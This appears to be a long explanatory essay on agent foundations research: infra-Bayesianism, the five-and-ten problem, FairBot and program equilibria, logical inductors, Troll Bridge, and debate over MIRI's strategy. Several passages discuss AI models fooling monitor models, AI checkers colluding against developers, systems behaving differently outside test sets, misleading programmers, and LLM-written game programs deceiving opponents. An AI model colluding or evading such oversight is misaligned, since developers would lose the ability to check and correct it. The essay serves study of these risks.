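The Alignment Research Center plans to record a neural network's structure as training adds it. Most cryptographers believe that programs can be scrambled using a method called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size always give the same outputs for the same inputs, no efficient observer could tell which of them a scrambled version came from. If a network's weights hid their structure this well, inspecting them after training could be hopeless. But according to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's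 Research*, a personal account by one of the center's researchers, the center does not yet have a single non-trivial, fully understood example of finding and using such structure.

According to the account, work on detecting good behaviour that arises "for the wrong reasons" is also mostly on hold, because nobody has turned the idea into a precise conjecture. That work would be the most directly relevant to deception. Without it, the center would still need to define a catastrophe whose probability it could estimate. The detector it suggests is a group of existing AI models that investigate each output, but a more capable model might fool them.

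### Planning for the worst case

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, deals with environments that an agent can't fully model. The usual guarantees for Bayesian learning assume that one of the agent's hypotheses describes the environment correctly. An agent inside a larger world can't have such a hypothesis, especially if that world contains other agents that reason about the first one.

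In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, called a credal set. It can state that every second digit in a sequence is 0, for example, and allow every possible pattern for the rest. A trader in logical induction has similar freedom to exploit one regularity and ignore everything else. If $C$ is the credal set and $U$ is the agent's total reward, the basic decision rule is to choose the policy $\pi$ that achieves

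$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P \in C}\ \mathbb{E}_{P,\pi}[U].$$

The agent judges each policy by its expected reward under the distribution least favourable to that policy, and picks the policy with the highest result. Suppose one option always gives a reward of 0.5, and another gives an average reward between 0.3 and 0.9, depending on things the agent can't model. The agent chooses the first option. A Bayesian who considered every average in that range equally likely would expect 0.6 from the second and choose it.

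Such caution is attractive when failures are catastrophic, but its usefulness depends on the credal set. If the set includes a possibility in which disaster happens whatever the agent does, every policy has the same worst case and the rule gives no basis for choosing between them. The rule also does not protect the agent from a real danger that the set leaves out.

Kosoy's broader learning-theoretic agenda is to prove theorems about what agents can learn and achieve, as a basis for designing aligned agents. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) gives a typical result for an agent that repeatedly chooses among several options, each with an unknown credal set. The agent's regret is the difference between the best option's worst-case payoff and what the agent earns. Kosoy proves that over $N$ rounds, total regret grows no faster than about $\sqrt{N}$, apart from logarithmic factors. The bound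 on average regret per round therefore shrinks about tenfold when the number of rounds grows a hundredfold.

The bound holds only in expectation, and the agent must know the number of rounds in advance. The bound also depends on several measures of how complex the hypotheses are, and Kosoy does not know whether all of them are necessary. She named reinforcement learning, in which actions also change the agent's later situation, as a natural next step. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) is a later paper on that problem.

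### How close each is to trained systems

| | Efficiency | Use on trained networks | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded inductive rationality | Slightly slower than the hypotheses it considers | A network can serve as a hypothesis, but the theory does not analyse its weights | Theorems about long-run rewards |
| Heuristic estimates | Faster than sampling for wide, shallow random networks | Partial progress with one trained layer | Theorems and experiments on random networks |
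| Infra-Bayesianism | Regret bounds limit the experience needed, not the computation | Concerns how to design a learner, not how to inspect an existing network | Regret bounds, with recent work on reinforcement learning |

Heuristic estimates are the most promising of these for checking an existing AI system, because the algorithm takes the network's actual weights as its input. They also have the clearest test of progress, since anyone can compare an estimate with the result of a very large sample. The Alignment Research Center has launched a public contest with the platform AIcrowd to improve its algorithms for random networks, but even a large improvement would not solve the harder problem of trained networks. BRIAs and infra-Bayesian agents are designs for learners, so their guarantees would apply to a language model only if someone showed that the model meets the relevant criterion.

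## Programs that decide by proof or by logical probability

Bounded inductive rationality avoids the question of what the options not taken would have yielded, which most earlier research on decision procedures tried to answer. The textbook method is to work out what each action would lead to and choose the action with the best outcome. This works when the outcome is a function of the action, as it is for someone playing a video game with a controller.

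A program that can read its own source code is part of the world it reasons about. To compare its options, it has to consider outputs it won't give. In ordinary logic, a false assumption implies everything. If a program will turn left, then "if it turns right, it gets a million dollars" is true, and so is "if it turns right, it gets nothing". Conditional probabilities have a similar problem. The probability of $B$ given $A$ is $\Pr(A \text{ and } B)/\Pr(A)$, which is 0/0 for an agent that is certain it won't do $A$.

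### The five-and-ten problem

*Embedded Agency* shows how badly this can go in a trivial choice. An agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it cares only about money. Let $A$ be the agent's output and $U$ the amount it gets. The world is a short program that sets $U$ equal to $A$. The agent knows the code of both programs and follows this procedure:

1. Search for proofs, up to some large limit, of sentences of the form "$(A=5 \rightarrow U=x)$ and $(A=10 \rightarrow U=y)$", where $x$ and $y$ can each be 0, 5 or 10.
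2. If the search finds a proof with $x > y$, take the 5.
3. Otherwise, take the 10.

The procedure looks sensible, because the agent takes the 5 only if it has proved that the 5 is better. But if the limit is high enough, it always takes the 5. Let $P$ be the sentence

$$(A=5 \rightarrow U=5) \ \text{ and } \ (A=10 \rightarrow U=0).$$

The argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose $P$ is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the 5, since 5 is more than 0.
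2. Then $A=5$ and $U=5$, so the first half of $P$ is true. The second half is also true, because $A=10$ is false and a false assumption implies anything.
3. So if $P$ is provable, it is true. The agent's theory can follow this reasoning from the code of the two programs, so it proves $\Box P \rightarrow P$.
4. By Löb's theorem, the theory proves $P$. The agent finds the proof and takes the 5.

Each of these steps is correct, and $P$ is true. The agent turns down the 10 because it has proved that taking it would pay nothing, which is true only because the agent turns it down. *Embedded Agency* calls this a spurious proof. Thinking for longer doesn't help, since the agent has already proved the misleading sentence.

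This agent is slightly rigged, because it takes the 5 when it finds a proof and the 10 by default. A fairer agent could look for any proof of what both actions yield, trying short proofs first. It would take the 10 here, since the straightforward proof is very short. But if the world is a more complicated program that does the same thing, the straightforward proof gets longer while the spurious ones barely do, so the agent finds a spurious proof first.

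A related weakness would let an adversary control some agents. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) considers an agent that takes an action whenever it sees a proof that it will. For any action, a proof that the agent will take it would make the agent take it, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. The remedy is for the agent to take one bill if it proves that it will take the other. If its theory is sound, the agent will never find such a proof, because finding one would make the conclusion false. The five-and-ten argument then fails at step 1, because showing that the agent would take the 5 requires first ruling out a proof that it takes the 5, and a theory generally can't rule out its own proofs in this way.

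### Attempts at logical counterfactuals

The agent needs logical counterfactuals, which are claims about what would happen if a program gave an output that it does not in fact give. For a program that takes the 5, "if this program took the 10, it would get 10 dollars" should be true, and "if it took the 10, it would get nothing" should be false. Most philosophical accounts of counterfactuals cover only events that could have happened, but a program's output follows from its code, so a different output would contradict arithmetic.

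One suggestion is that an agent can never be sure what it will do, because its hardware might fail. This avoids dividing by zero but can produce absurd estimates. In an example from *Embedded Agency*, an agent almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to be disastrous, because a damaged agent would do many other harmful things. If it goes left only for that reason, its choice isn't based on anything about the paths themselves.

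People find the five-and-ten problem easy because they look at it from outside. They imagine different agents facing the same choice and see that those who take the 10 do better. This assumes the world is already divided into an agent and everything else, but a program inside the world doesn't start with that division.

Yudkowsky and Soares tried to provide one in 2017 with functional decision theory. An agent following the theory treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and chooses the output that would be best, given that every copy of the function produces the same one. It therefore cooperates with an exact copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma. To implement the theory, a program would have to find every part of the world that depends on its function, then determine what would change if the output were different. The second step again requires a logical counterfactual.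 For agents that are merely similar, *Embedded Agency* suggests that control should fall sharply as the correlation between their decisions weakens, but it gives no formula for this.

Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, has the agent do whatever its earlier self would have committed to. *Embedded Agency* illustrates it with a card game. Alice gets a high or a low card with equal probability and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability $p$ that it is high. Bob does best by being honest, and Alice loses $p^2$ dollars. If she has a low card, showing it reduces her loss to zero. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose a dollar whenever she has one, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows a card, Bob says 50% every time and she loses only 25 cents.

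An updateless program therefore has to choose a policy, which gives an action for every possible observation. Alice has only four policies, but an agent with two actions and twenty yes-or-no observations has $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$. The earlier self also has to foresee every situation, which an agent smaller than its world can't do.

### FairBot

The clearest success came from programs that act on proofs about another program. Suppose two programs read each other's code and then play the prisoner's dilemma once, with the same payoffs as before: each gets 2 if both cooperate, and a lone defector gets 3. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a pair of programs in which neither player would gain by submitting a different one. His example program cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Two copies get 2 each, but adding a comment to one copy's code makes them both defect.

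*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) analysed a less fragile program called FairBot. It cooperates if Peano arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. If Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

When two FairBots meet, each seems to be waiting for a proof that the other will cooperate, so one might expect both searches to fail. In fact they cooperate, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed. Let $A$ be the claim that the first FairBot cooperates and $B$ the claim that the second does. The proof works even if different people wrote the two programs:

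1. From the code, arithmetic proves $\Box A \rightarrow B$ and $\Box B \rightarrow A$, since each program cooperates if the other provably does.
2. It follows that $(\Box A \text{ and } \Box B) \rightarrow (A \text{ and } B)$.
3. A proof of "$A$ and $B$" provides a proof of each, so $\Box(A \text{ and } B) \rightarrow (\Box A \text{ and } \Box B)$.
4. Combining these gives $\Box(A \text{ and } B) \rightarrow (A \text{ and } B)$.
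5. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic proves "$A$ and $B$". Both programs find the proof and cooperate.

The same kind of reasoning misleads the agent in the five-and-ten problem, but here it leads to a good outcome. The result depends on which proof the program searches for. If a program instead cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent defects, it will defect against itself, by the same argument with the two actions swapped.

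FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, earning 2 when it could have had 3. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to exploit such programs. PrudentBot cooperates only if both of these hold:

- Peano arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- Peano arithmetic, with the added axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent, proves that the opponent defects against a program that always defects.

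An unconditional cooperator fails the second test. FairBot passes it, but only because of the extra axiom. Proving that FairBot defects against a defector requires showing that arithmetic doesn't prove the false claim that the defector cooperates, and this can't be shown within arithmetic without assuming that arithmetic is consistent. Once the second test is passed, the first leads to the same loop as before, so PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself.

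### Programs with a limit on proof length

FairBot as defined may search forever. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) studied FairBot$_k$, which considers only proofs of at most $k$ characters. He asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what FairBot$_k$ would do against itself. All of them either predicted defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

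Write $\Box_k P$ for "$P$ has a proof of at most $k$ characters", and let $p(k)$ be a statement about the number $k$. Critch proved that if a theory proves

$$\Box_{f(k)}\, p(k) \rightarrow p(k) \quad \text{for every } k,$$

then there is some threshold beyond which it proves $p(k)$ for every $k$. The limit $f(k)$ has to grow fast enough to leave room for the steps of Löb's argument. Writing down the number $k$ takes about $\log k$ characters, so these steps lengthen slowly as $k$ grows and eventually fit.

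Let $p(k)$ be the claim that FairBot$_k$ cooperates with itself. If $p(k)$ has a proof of at most $k$ characters, FairBot$_k$ finds it and cooperates, so $\Box_k\, p(k) \rightarrow p(k)$. By the theorem, FairBot$_k$ cooperates with itself for every sufficiently large $k$. Critch extended this result to pairs of different programs with different limits, provided that each program cooperates when it finds a proof that the other cooperates and searches further when the other's code is longer.

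The theorem doesn't specify how large $k$ must be. *Math for AI safety* lists this as an open problem, and suggests starting with a table of the smallest $k$ that works for two simple programs in a weak theory.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) verifies in Lean that FairBot$_k$ cooperates with itself. The formalisation has about 159,000 lines, most of them written by Claude models over about two months. About 96,000 of those lines show that the theory's proofs can be checked within the theory itself with a limited amount of work. Critch had thought it reasonable to expect this work to grow in proportion to a proof's length. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16, which is enough for the theorem.

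They also determined what FairBot$_k$ and its mirror image do when they play each other, a problem that Critch, Dennis and Russell posed in 2022. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns each program into the other and every proof into another of the same length, so the two programs must choose opposite actions. Since FairBot$_k$ never cooperates with a defector, it defects and its mirror image cooperates.

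A program called DIMCID defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, you will defect". The 2022 paper claimed that DIMCID cooperates with an unconditional cooperator, but Duclaux and colleagues proved that, with a large enough limit, it defects against every program. A proof of the quoted sentence would make DIMCID defect, so "I cooperate" would be false and the whole sentence would be true. By Löb's theorem, the sentence is therefore provable. The five-and-ten problem thus arose in a program that experts had designed and analysed.

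PrudentBot's behavior is less clear. If both of its searches have the limit $k$, the second requires a short proof that another search of about the same length fails. Whether such a proof exists depends on an open question, namely whether a theory can prove, in about $n$ symbols, that it contains no contradiction of length $n$. If it can, bounded PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot$_k$. If not, PrudentBot defects against all 14 programs that Duclaux and colleagues tried, including itself. A much higher limit for the second search should avoid the problem, but it would make an already impractical program even slower.

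Instead of using proofs, a program can simulate its opponent and copy the result, but two such programs would simulate each other forever. To prevent this, each program can have a small probability, such as 5%, of cooperating without running a simulation. The chain of simulations then ends after about 20 levels on average, but the program also cooperates with a defector 5% of the time. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) describes this program and several proof-based ones that cooperate with themselves. One of these cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the opponent's.

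### Deciding with a logical inductor

An agent can't find the proofs it needs for most decisions, so it could instead use the probabilities that a logical inductor assigns to sentences. It would estimate the payoff of taking the 10 by weighting each possible payoff by its probability given "$A=10$". For a payoff of 10, that weight is the probability of "$A=10$ and $U=10$" divided by the probability of "$A=10$". It would estimate the payoff of the other bill the same way, then take the bill with the higher estimate.

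*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* shows that this agent may never learn to take the 10. If the market's initial prices imply that taking the 10 pays nothing, the agent takes the 5 every day, and the price of "$A=10$" falls towards zero. A trader can bet that the 10 pays more if the agent takes it, but the agent never does, so the bet never pays off. Because no trader can profit from the error, it can persist forever in a market that is still a logical inductor.

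The usual remedy is forced exploration, in which the agent occasionally takes an action that it thinks is worse. In one version, the agent takes a different action whenever it is too sure what it will do. If the agent takes the 10 on one day in a hundred, traders can profit from the error in its estimate, and their trades improve the estimate. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat those days as a special case and learn nothing about the others. As in bounded inductive rationality, the agent may also have to test a disastrous action.

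Even harmless exploration can mislead an agent, because it shows only what happens when the agent acts unpredictably. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of an agent applying for a job as a security guard, whose interviewer can read its source code. A rare, random theft might go unpunished because the interviewer couldn't have predicted it. But if the agent concluded from this that stealing is worthwhile and made it a policy, the interviewer would see that policy in the code and reject the agent.

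The same thing happens in Newcomb's problem. A predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone and leave a second box containing a thousand dollars. If the agent takes both boxes only as a random experiment, the predictor can't predict it, and the million is still there. The agent learns that taking both boxes pays a thousand dollars more, but once it takes both regularly, the predictor expects this and leaves the closed box empty.

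The other obstacle in the title concerns updateless reasoning. In the card game, Alice's earlier self knew the odds and could make a good commitment, but a logical inductor's earlier self had done less computation, and its prices may have been badly wrong. An agent that defers to those prices discards what it has since worked out, while one that uses its current prices can't make Alice's kind of commitment. Nobody has a good rule for which calculations such an agent should ignore.

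### Troll Bridge

Demski's *Troll Bridge* describes a problem that undermines even agents that reason carefully, and credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent can cross a bridge or stay put. A troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. Crossing safely is worth 1, staying 0.5 and an explosion 0. Almost everyone believes that arithmetic is consistent, so the agent should cross.

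Suppose an agent crosses only if it can prove in Peano arithmetic that crossing gives it 1. Let $Q$ be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets 0".

1. Suppose $Q$ is provable and the agent crosses anyway. It must have proved that crossing pays 1.
2. Crossing can't pay both 0 and 1, so arithmetic proves that the agent doesn't cross.
3. But the agent does cross, and arithmetic can prove this by tracing its program. Arithmetic is therefore inconsistent.
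4. The troll then blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. So if $Q$ is provable, $Q$ is true.

By Löb's theorem, arithmetic proves $Q$. The agent then stays where it is because crossing would be a sign that its own reasoning is broken. *Troll Bridge* compares this to the Smoking Lesion, a thought experiment in which a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. Someone who avoids smoking because it would be evidence of the lesion gives up a pleasure without reducing the risk of cancer.

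Agents that use probabilities can fail in the same way if they become certain of whatever they prove. According to *passing troll bridge*, a logical inductor that raises a sentence's price to 100% as soon as it is proved probably learns not to cross. The original 2016 inductor has a different loophole that appears to allow the same failure.

An agent can cross if its counterfactuals can contradict its proofs, for instance by assuming that crossing has no effect on whether arithmetic is consistent. But someone then has to decide which proofs the agent may disregard when it considers an action. An agent that never crosses won't be corrected by experience, because it never observes the result of crossing.

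### What remains open from 2016

Garrabrant and colleagues left four of their 17 properties to later work: efficiency, good decisions, good use of old evidence, and sensible answers to questions whose assumptions contradict logic. Bounded inductive rationality has since partly addressed decisions. Nobody seems to have achieved the other three for logical inductors.

### Testing the programs

Nobody appears to have run FairBot$_k$ with a limit large enough for Critch's theorem to apply. The search is finite but far too slow, so Duclaux and colleagues proved what each program would do. They determined the outcome for 69 of the 78 pairings among 12 programs, and the other nine depend on open questions like the one about PrudentBot. Barasz and colleagues could check their results more easily. Programs like FairBot and PrudentBot correspond to formulas in a logic of provability, and a computer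 can use these formulas to work out what the programs do without searching for proofs.

People have also entered ordinary programs in tournaments. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), analysing code was so unreliable in a 2013 tournament that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. The organisers of a later tournament gave entrants a safe way to simulate their opponents instead.

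Duclaux and colleagues studied what happens when programs have only partial information about each other. Each of eight programs received a signal about which program it faced, and cooperated if it assigned a high enough probability to facing one it would normally cooperate with. They then simulated populations in which programs with higher payoffs became more common. When programs required a probability of at least 80%, every population ended in mutual defection if the signal removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent, and in full cooperation if it removed 48%. When they required only 50%, the threshold was 14% for signals based on behaviour and 7% for signals based on code. These sharp thresholds depend on the assumption that the missing short proofs of consistency don't exist. Under the opposite assumption, populations still cooperated when the signal was informative enough, but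 there was no single threshold.

For alignment, this result is mainly a warning, because developers may use one AI system to check another, and cooperation between the two could then mean collusion against the developers. Duclaux and colleagues also prove that if each player can always change its action without changing what the other observes, access to information about programs does not change the stable outcomes. Black-box tests often leave room for such changes, because a program can behave differently on inputs outside the test set. This makes collusion harder to sustain, but also makes the tests less reliable for developers.

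### Language models as players

Language models can predict what a program or a written strategy will do from its text, without proving anything. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well leading models predict and classify programs. They also had models write programs that played each other repeatedly, in pairs and in evolving populations. Some of the programs were cooperative, but others maximised their payoff or deceived their opponents, so access to the code does not by itself make models cooperate.

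*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) takes FairBot as a theoretical example, but uses language models as approximate interpreters of each other's policies. This is practical where a proof search is not. However, it loses FairBot's guarantee against exploitation because a model can misread a policy.

In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, language models judge published strategies. The paper reports that the same reasoning that leads players to defect when an opponent's policy is hidden leads them to cooperate conditionally when they can read it. It concludes that defection in one-off games may depend as much on what players can see as on the players themselves. It notes that the strategies that did well in its tournament resemble functional decision theory.

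*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tests a weaker kind of transparency, in which models receive a signal of how similar they are to each other, and finds that this can lead them to cooperate. One of its measures counts how often two models give the same answer to multiple-choice questions about decision theory, with the options shuffled. Some questions test attitudes, such as whether to cooperate with an exact copy in the prisoner's dilemma. Others test reasoning, such as whether someone facing a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes should wear a sleep mask.

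Two models answering at random would agree on about 34.1% of these questions, so an agreement rate of 60% is only about 39% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The models may also agree on the reasoning questions just because both answer correctly, which is poor evidence that they would make the same choice when they play each other.

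## Do theorems about ideal reasoners help with trained systems?

Nobody trains a language model to search for proofs about its own code, so results about FairBot or logical inductors can help with alignment only if they carry over to systems that work very differently. In *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (Dewey, 2017), Daniel Dewey, who then led the grant-maker Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, says that he and his colleagues spent more than 100 hours trying to write down the case for this research. Pieced together from what its supporters have written, the argument has four steps:

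1. Nobody has a sound account of how an agent with limited computing power should reason about a world that contains the agent itself.
2. Without one, people can't say exactly what an aligned, highly capable system would be, so they can't check whether they have built one.
3. What theorists learn about ideal reasoners carries over to real ones, as concepts, algorithms or guarantees.
4. Methods developed on weaker systems may fail on stronger ones, so experiments on today's models can't replace the theory.

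### Is there a theory to find?

Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* describes a gap in traditional models of rational action, which treat the agent as separate from its environment. Even critics accept that this kind of gap exists. Dewey agreed with most of MIRI's complaints about existing theories such as AIXI, a formal model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, but he doubted that filling the gap would help.

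There may also be no tidy theory to find. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, points out that planets follow simple equations, but that people who study what makes others happy, or which startups succeed, learn more from experiments than from elegant formulas. An anonymous reply to Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, quotes Ngo and adds that computation may be unusual among everyday ideas because it has a neat definition. Soares answered a similar doubt in his comments on Dewey's essay. He argued that Bayes's theorem and Judea Pearl's mathematics of causation already apply to AI, which suggests that AI is the kind of subject that has a basic theory.

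One way to judge a theory of ideal reasoning is to check whether independent definitions agree, as they did for computation. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing published very different definitions of computation that covered exactly the same functions, which was strong evidence that both described a single concept. Decision theory has not converged in this way, and causal and functional decision theory recommend different actions in Newcomb's problem. The theory of belief has done better, since the logical induction criterion implies many properties that people had wanted for separate reasons.

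### Saying what an aligned system is

Wentworth (2022), in *Why Agent Foundations?*, starts with the obvious way to align an AI system, which is to train it on outcomes that people have labelled good or bad. Some labels will be wrong, so the system learns to make outcomes look good. It may also learn a goal that matches the labels only in training. Neither fault matters much until the system optimises hard. Wentworth compares this to a story about a Soviet factory that made tiny, useless nails when planners rewarded number, and huge, useless ones when they rewarded weight.

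His remedy is what he calls a "True Name", a mathematical definition that holds up however hard anyone optimises against it. His example is a device that leaks radio signals. Engineers might require that the leaked signal have no correlation with the secret inside. But suppose the secret $X$ is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the leaked signal is $Y = X^2$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[XY] - \mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y] = \mathbb{E}[X^3] - 0 = 0,$$

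so the correlation is zero, yet anyone who picks up a 0 knows that the secret is 0. The right measure is mutual information, which here is about 0.92 bits out of the secret's 1.58. If the engineers get it down to zero, no analysis of the signal can reveal anything about the secret.

Wentworth wants equally robust definitions of goals, optimisation and abstraction. With them, engineers could inspect a trained network for goals that nobody intended, which would help because there is no formal statement of "does not deceive". His example also shows the limits of such a definition, since the secret could still leak through the power supply even if the radio signal had zero mutual information with it.

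Paul Christiano disputes the need for this much precision. In a passage that Dewey quotes, Christiano argues that an AI system needs only the vaguest understanding of people to guess that they would not approve of being killed. He describes a "massive crater" of good-enough behaviour around the ideal, and argues that an AI system anywhere inside it would ask users what to do and avoid manipulating them. Dewey therefore thought it more promising to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. In the comments, Christiano added that logical inductors have reliability problems much like those of machine learning, so the theory would not avoid them.

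Language models partly support Christiano's argument, since they can usually tell what people would object to. But Soares and Fallenstein worried that a system might understand the intention and not act on it. Christiano's argument works only if training makes the system act on what it understands and the remaining errors shrink as the system becomes more capable.

### What the history of science shows

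Useful theory has often followed practice. Wentworth concedes that people got good nails through competition and reputation long before anyone had a robust mathematical theory of markets. The one-time pad, a cipher that uses each random key only once, seemed obviously secure before anyone could prove it. Developers might similarly stumble on a way to align AI without a theory. But Wentworth argues that people also got markets and encryption wrong many times, sometimes disastrously, because without a theory it is hard to tell which details matter.

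Altair lists cases where theory came first. Turing worked out what computers could do before anyone built a modern one, and physicists developed much of the theory of quantum computing before the machines existed. Nuclear physicists got the first reactions and detonations mostly right on the first try, and cosmologists explained the origin of the universe without being able to experiment on it. Altair says he struggles to see how experiments would be relevant to his own work. He believes theorists already have enough information about agents and only need to understand it.

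Most of these cases don't support working without data. The nuclear physicists had spent years measuring how neutrons behave in uranium, and cosmologists had telescope observations. These cases show that a theory can be right about something nobody has built, provided that people have tested the theory's components. Turing's work comes closer to theory without data, although he modeled his machines on human clerks who calculated by fixed rules.

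Other theories never found a use. Nineteenth-century physicists spent decades looking for the ether, the medium they thought light travelled through, but it didn't exist. Dewey couldn't find a case where a complete axiomatic description of an AI system had helped anyone design or fix one. However, two accomplished machine-learning researchers had told him that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration. Soares replied that AIXI had little influence partly because it combined ideas the field was already using.

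The anonymous critic of Altair argues that such lists mislead because people remember the theories that worked, while most pure mathematics never finds a practical use. Another commenter, aysja, answered that most experiments are forgotten too. In her view, a few successes such as information theory were valuable enough to justify a low success rate. The critic replied that those theories lasted because scientists tested them and rejected competing theories. This is the stronger point against agent foundations as Altair practises it, because a researcher who runs no experiments has no comparable way to discard a consistent theory that describes nothing real.

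### From ideal reasoners to neural networks

The most serious objection is that developers don't build trained networks from theories of reasoning. Earlier researchers tended to picture an AI system with a decision procedure that engineers could describe briefly and separate from its knowledge of the world. In a language model, the same weights contain both, and concepts such as "cause" or "hypothesis" emerge during training. Soares himself expects the first artificial minds to be a "terrible spaghetti-code mess" with no clearly separate goal.

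In 2017, Dewey gave about a 20% chance that this research, if it matured and little other alignment research took place, would significantly help people build aligned AI. He lowered this to about 10% after allowing for other alignment research. One reason for his doubt was that few AI researchers had become strong advocates of the work, even among the seven computer science professors and one graduate student who had reviewed MIRI's papers. He did not think poor communication explained this, since the reviewers had mostly described the papers accurately.

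Soares replied that he wanted to avoid early design choices that seem minor but make a system very hard to align later. He compared them to an early 1970s decision about how the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text, which still causes security flaws.

The comparison with C fits a project in which people choose how the system reasons. The developers of a language model choose its data, training objective and architecture, but training determines how it reasons. To be useful to them, the theory has to inform those choices or show how to recognise good reasoning in the finished weights.

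### Whether stronger systems will behave differently

According to Soares, MIRI based its research on failures it expected. For example, a system's real objective might match the intended one while the system is weak but diverge once it becomes powerful, or the system might mislead its programmers because their false beliefs would help it succeed. A contributor to the discussion *Agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy* argues that theory is the only option because no superintelligence exists to experiment on.

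Dewey thought it more likely that some informative failures would appear early enough for researchers to learn from them, but he conceded that he was fairly sure others would not. For example, a system might behave well only until it is powerful enough to misbehave.

Theorists also face the gap between weak and strong systems. A theorem about an ideal reasoner applies to a future AI system only to the extent that the system resembles that reasoner, and today's models may well resemble the system more than the ideal reasoner does. Altair's August 2025 claim that existing models don't display the behaviour he wants to understand is also harder to defend now. The Claude agent that spent 19 hours attacking a verified compression library was pursuing a goal over a long task, even if not in the sense Altair has in mind. His critic had already asked why anyone should trust a theory of agents that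 didn't apply to either language models or people.

### Why MIRI changed course

MIRI was founded in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because Yudkowsky assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He decided this was wrong, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003. It concentrated on agent foundations from 2013, then in 2017 moved its main effort to new projects that involved far more programming.

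In December 2020 Soares announced that the newer projects had "largely failed". MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) describes the part that had most excited him as an attempt to find practical foundations for AI that people could align, without relying on gradient descent, the method developers use to train neural networks. He was not judging the work on logical induction or decision theory. In the same update, MIRI named infra-Bayesianism and Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a mathematical treatment of the boundary between an agent and its world, as its most interesting published research of the year.

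MIRI (2024) says it scaled back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021. The agent foundations team stayed the same size through 2022, but the institute did not try to expand it. In 2023 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It did so mainly because it had become more doubtful that technical research would succeed unless policy allowed more time, and because the public and policymakers had taken the risk more seriously than it expected. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median forecast was that artificial general intelligence was nine years away.

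If lack of time is the only problem with this research, a long halt to AI development would make it worth expanding, and anyone who expects slower AI progress than MIRI does should value it more. But extra time won't help if the theory doesn't carry over to real systems. MIRI mainly cited the lack of time, but it also said that the whole field, itself included, had made little progress relative to what was needed. Soares and Yudkowsky went further and held that people should find ways to enhance human intelligence before attempting technical alignment.

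Not everyone agreed. Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI researcher, wrote in a footnote to the announcement that research was MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term, and that its experience in agent foundations could support work on safety standards. One reader estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed their own lines of attack on alignment, many of them starting from similar assumptions. If so, slow progress is weak evidence that the problem is intractable. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, an employee giving a personal opinion called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" because many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency. But influencing discussions is much easier than influencing how anyone builds or checks AI systems.

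### Those who continued

The research continued in several places. Demski has extended the work on trust between agents, and he and Eisenstat are developing condensation, a theory of how to divide a description of data into reusable parts. Kosoy continues her learning-theoretic agenda, and Oesterheld and Conitzer work on bounded rationality and program games at Carnegie Mellon University. Altair runs Dovetail, a group that uses foundational mathematics to study the nature of AI agents.

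AI systems may not speed this work up as much as they have sped up proving theorems. In *AI for agent foundations etc*, a discussion from March 2026, one researcher reports that he and a colleague try language models almost every day. He says the models find known results and sometimes complete a dense but conceptually simple proof, but are almost always useless for anything new. His report may already be out of date, because it came before most of the mathematical results that AI companies announced later in the year.

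### How to tell whether the theory transfers

Dewey said he would be most likely to change his mind if somebody used a complete theoretical description of an AI system to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real one. The clearest success would be a method derived from the theory that works better on a trained model than methods developed without it. Heuristic estimates are the nearest candidate, but they have outperformed sampling only on random networks, and they draw more on the way number theorists reason than on logical induction.

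Some evidence suggests that an ideal theory can inspire a working method. In 2025 Peter Bloem showed that a network predicts text better if it is first trained on a task modelled on Solomonoff's ideal predictor. This makes the network more capable but no easier to align, so it supports only part of what alignment researchers need. The experiments in which language models play games with visible source code are weaker evidence, because they use the theory's set-up but not its theorems.

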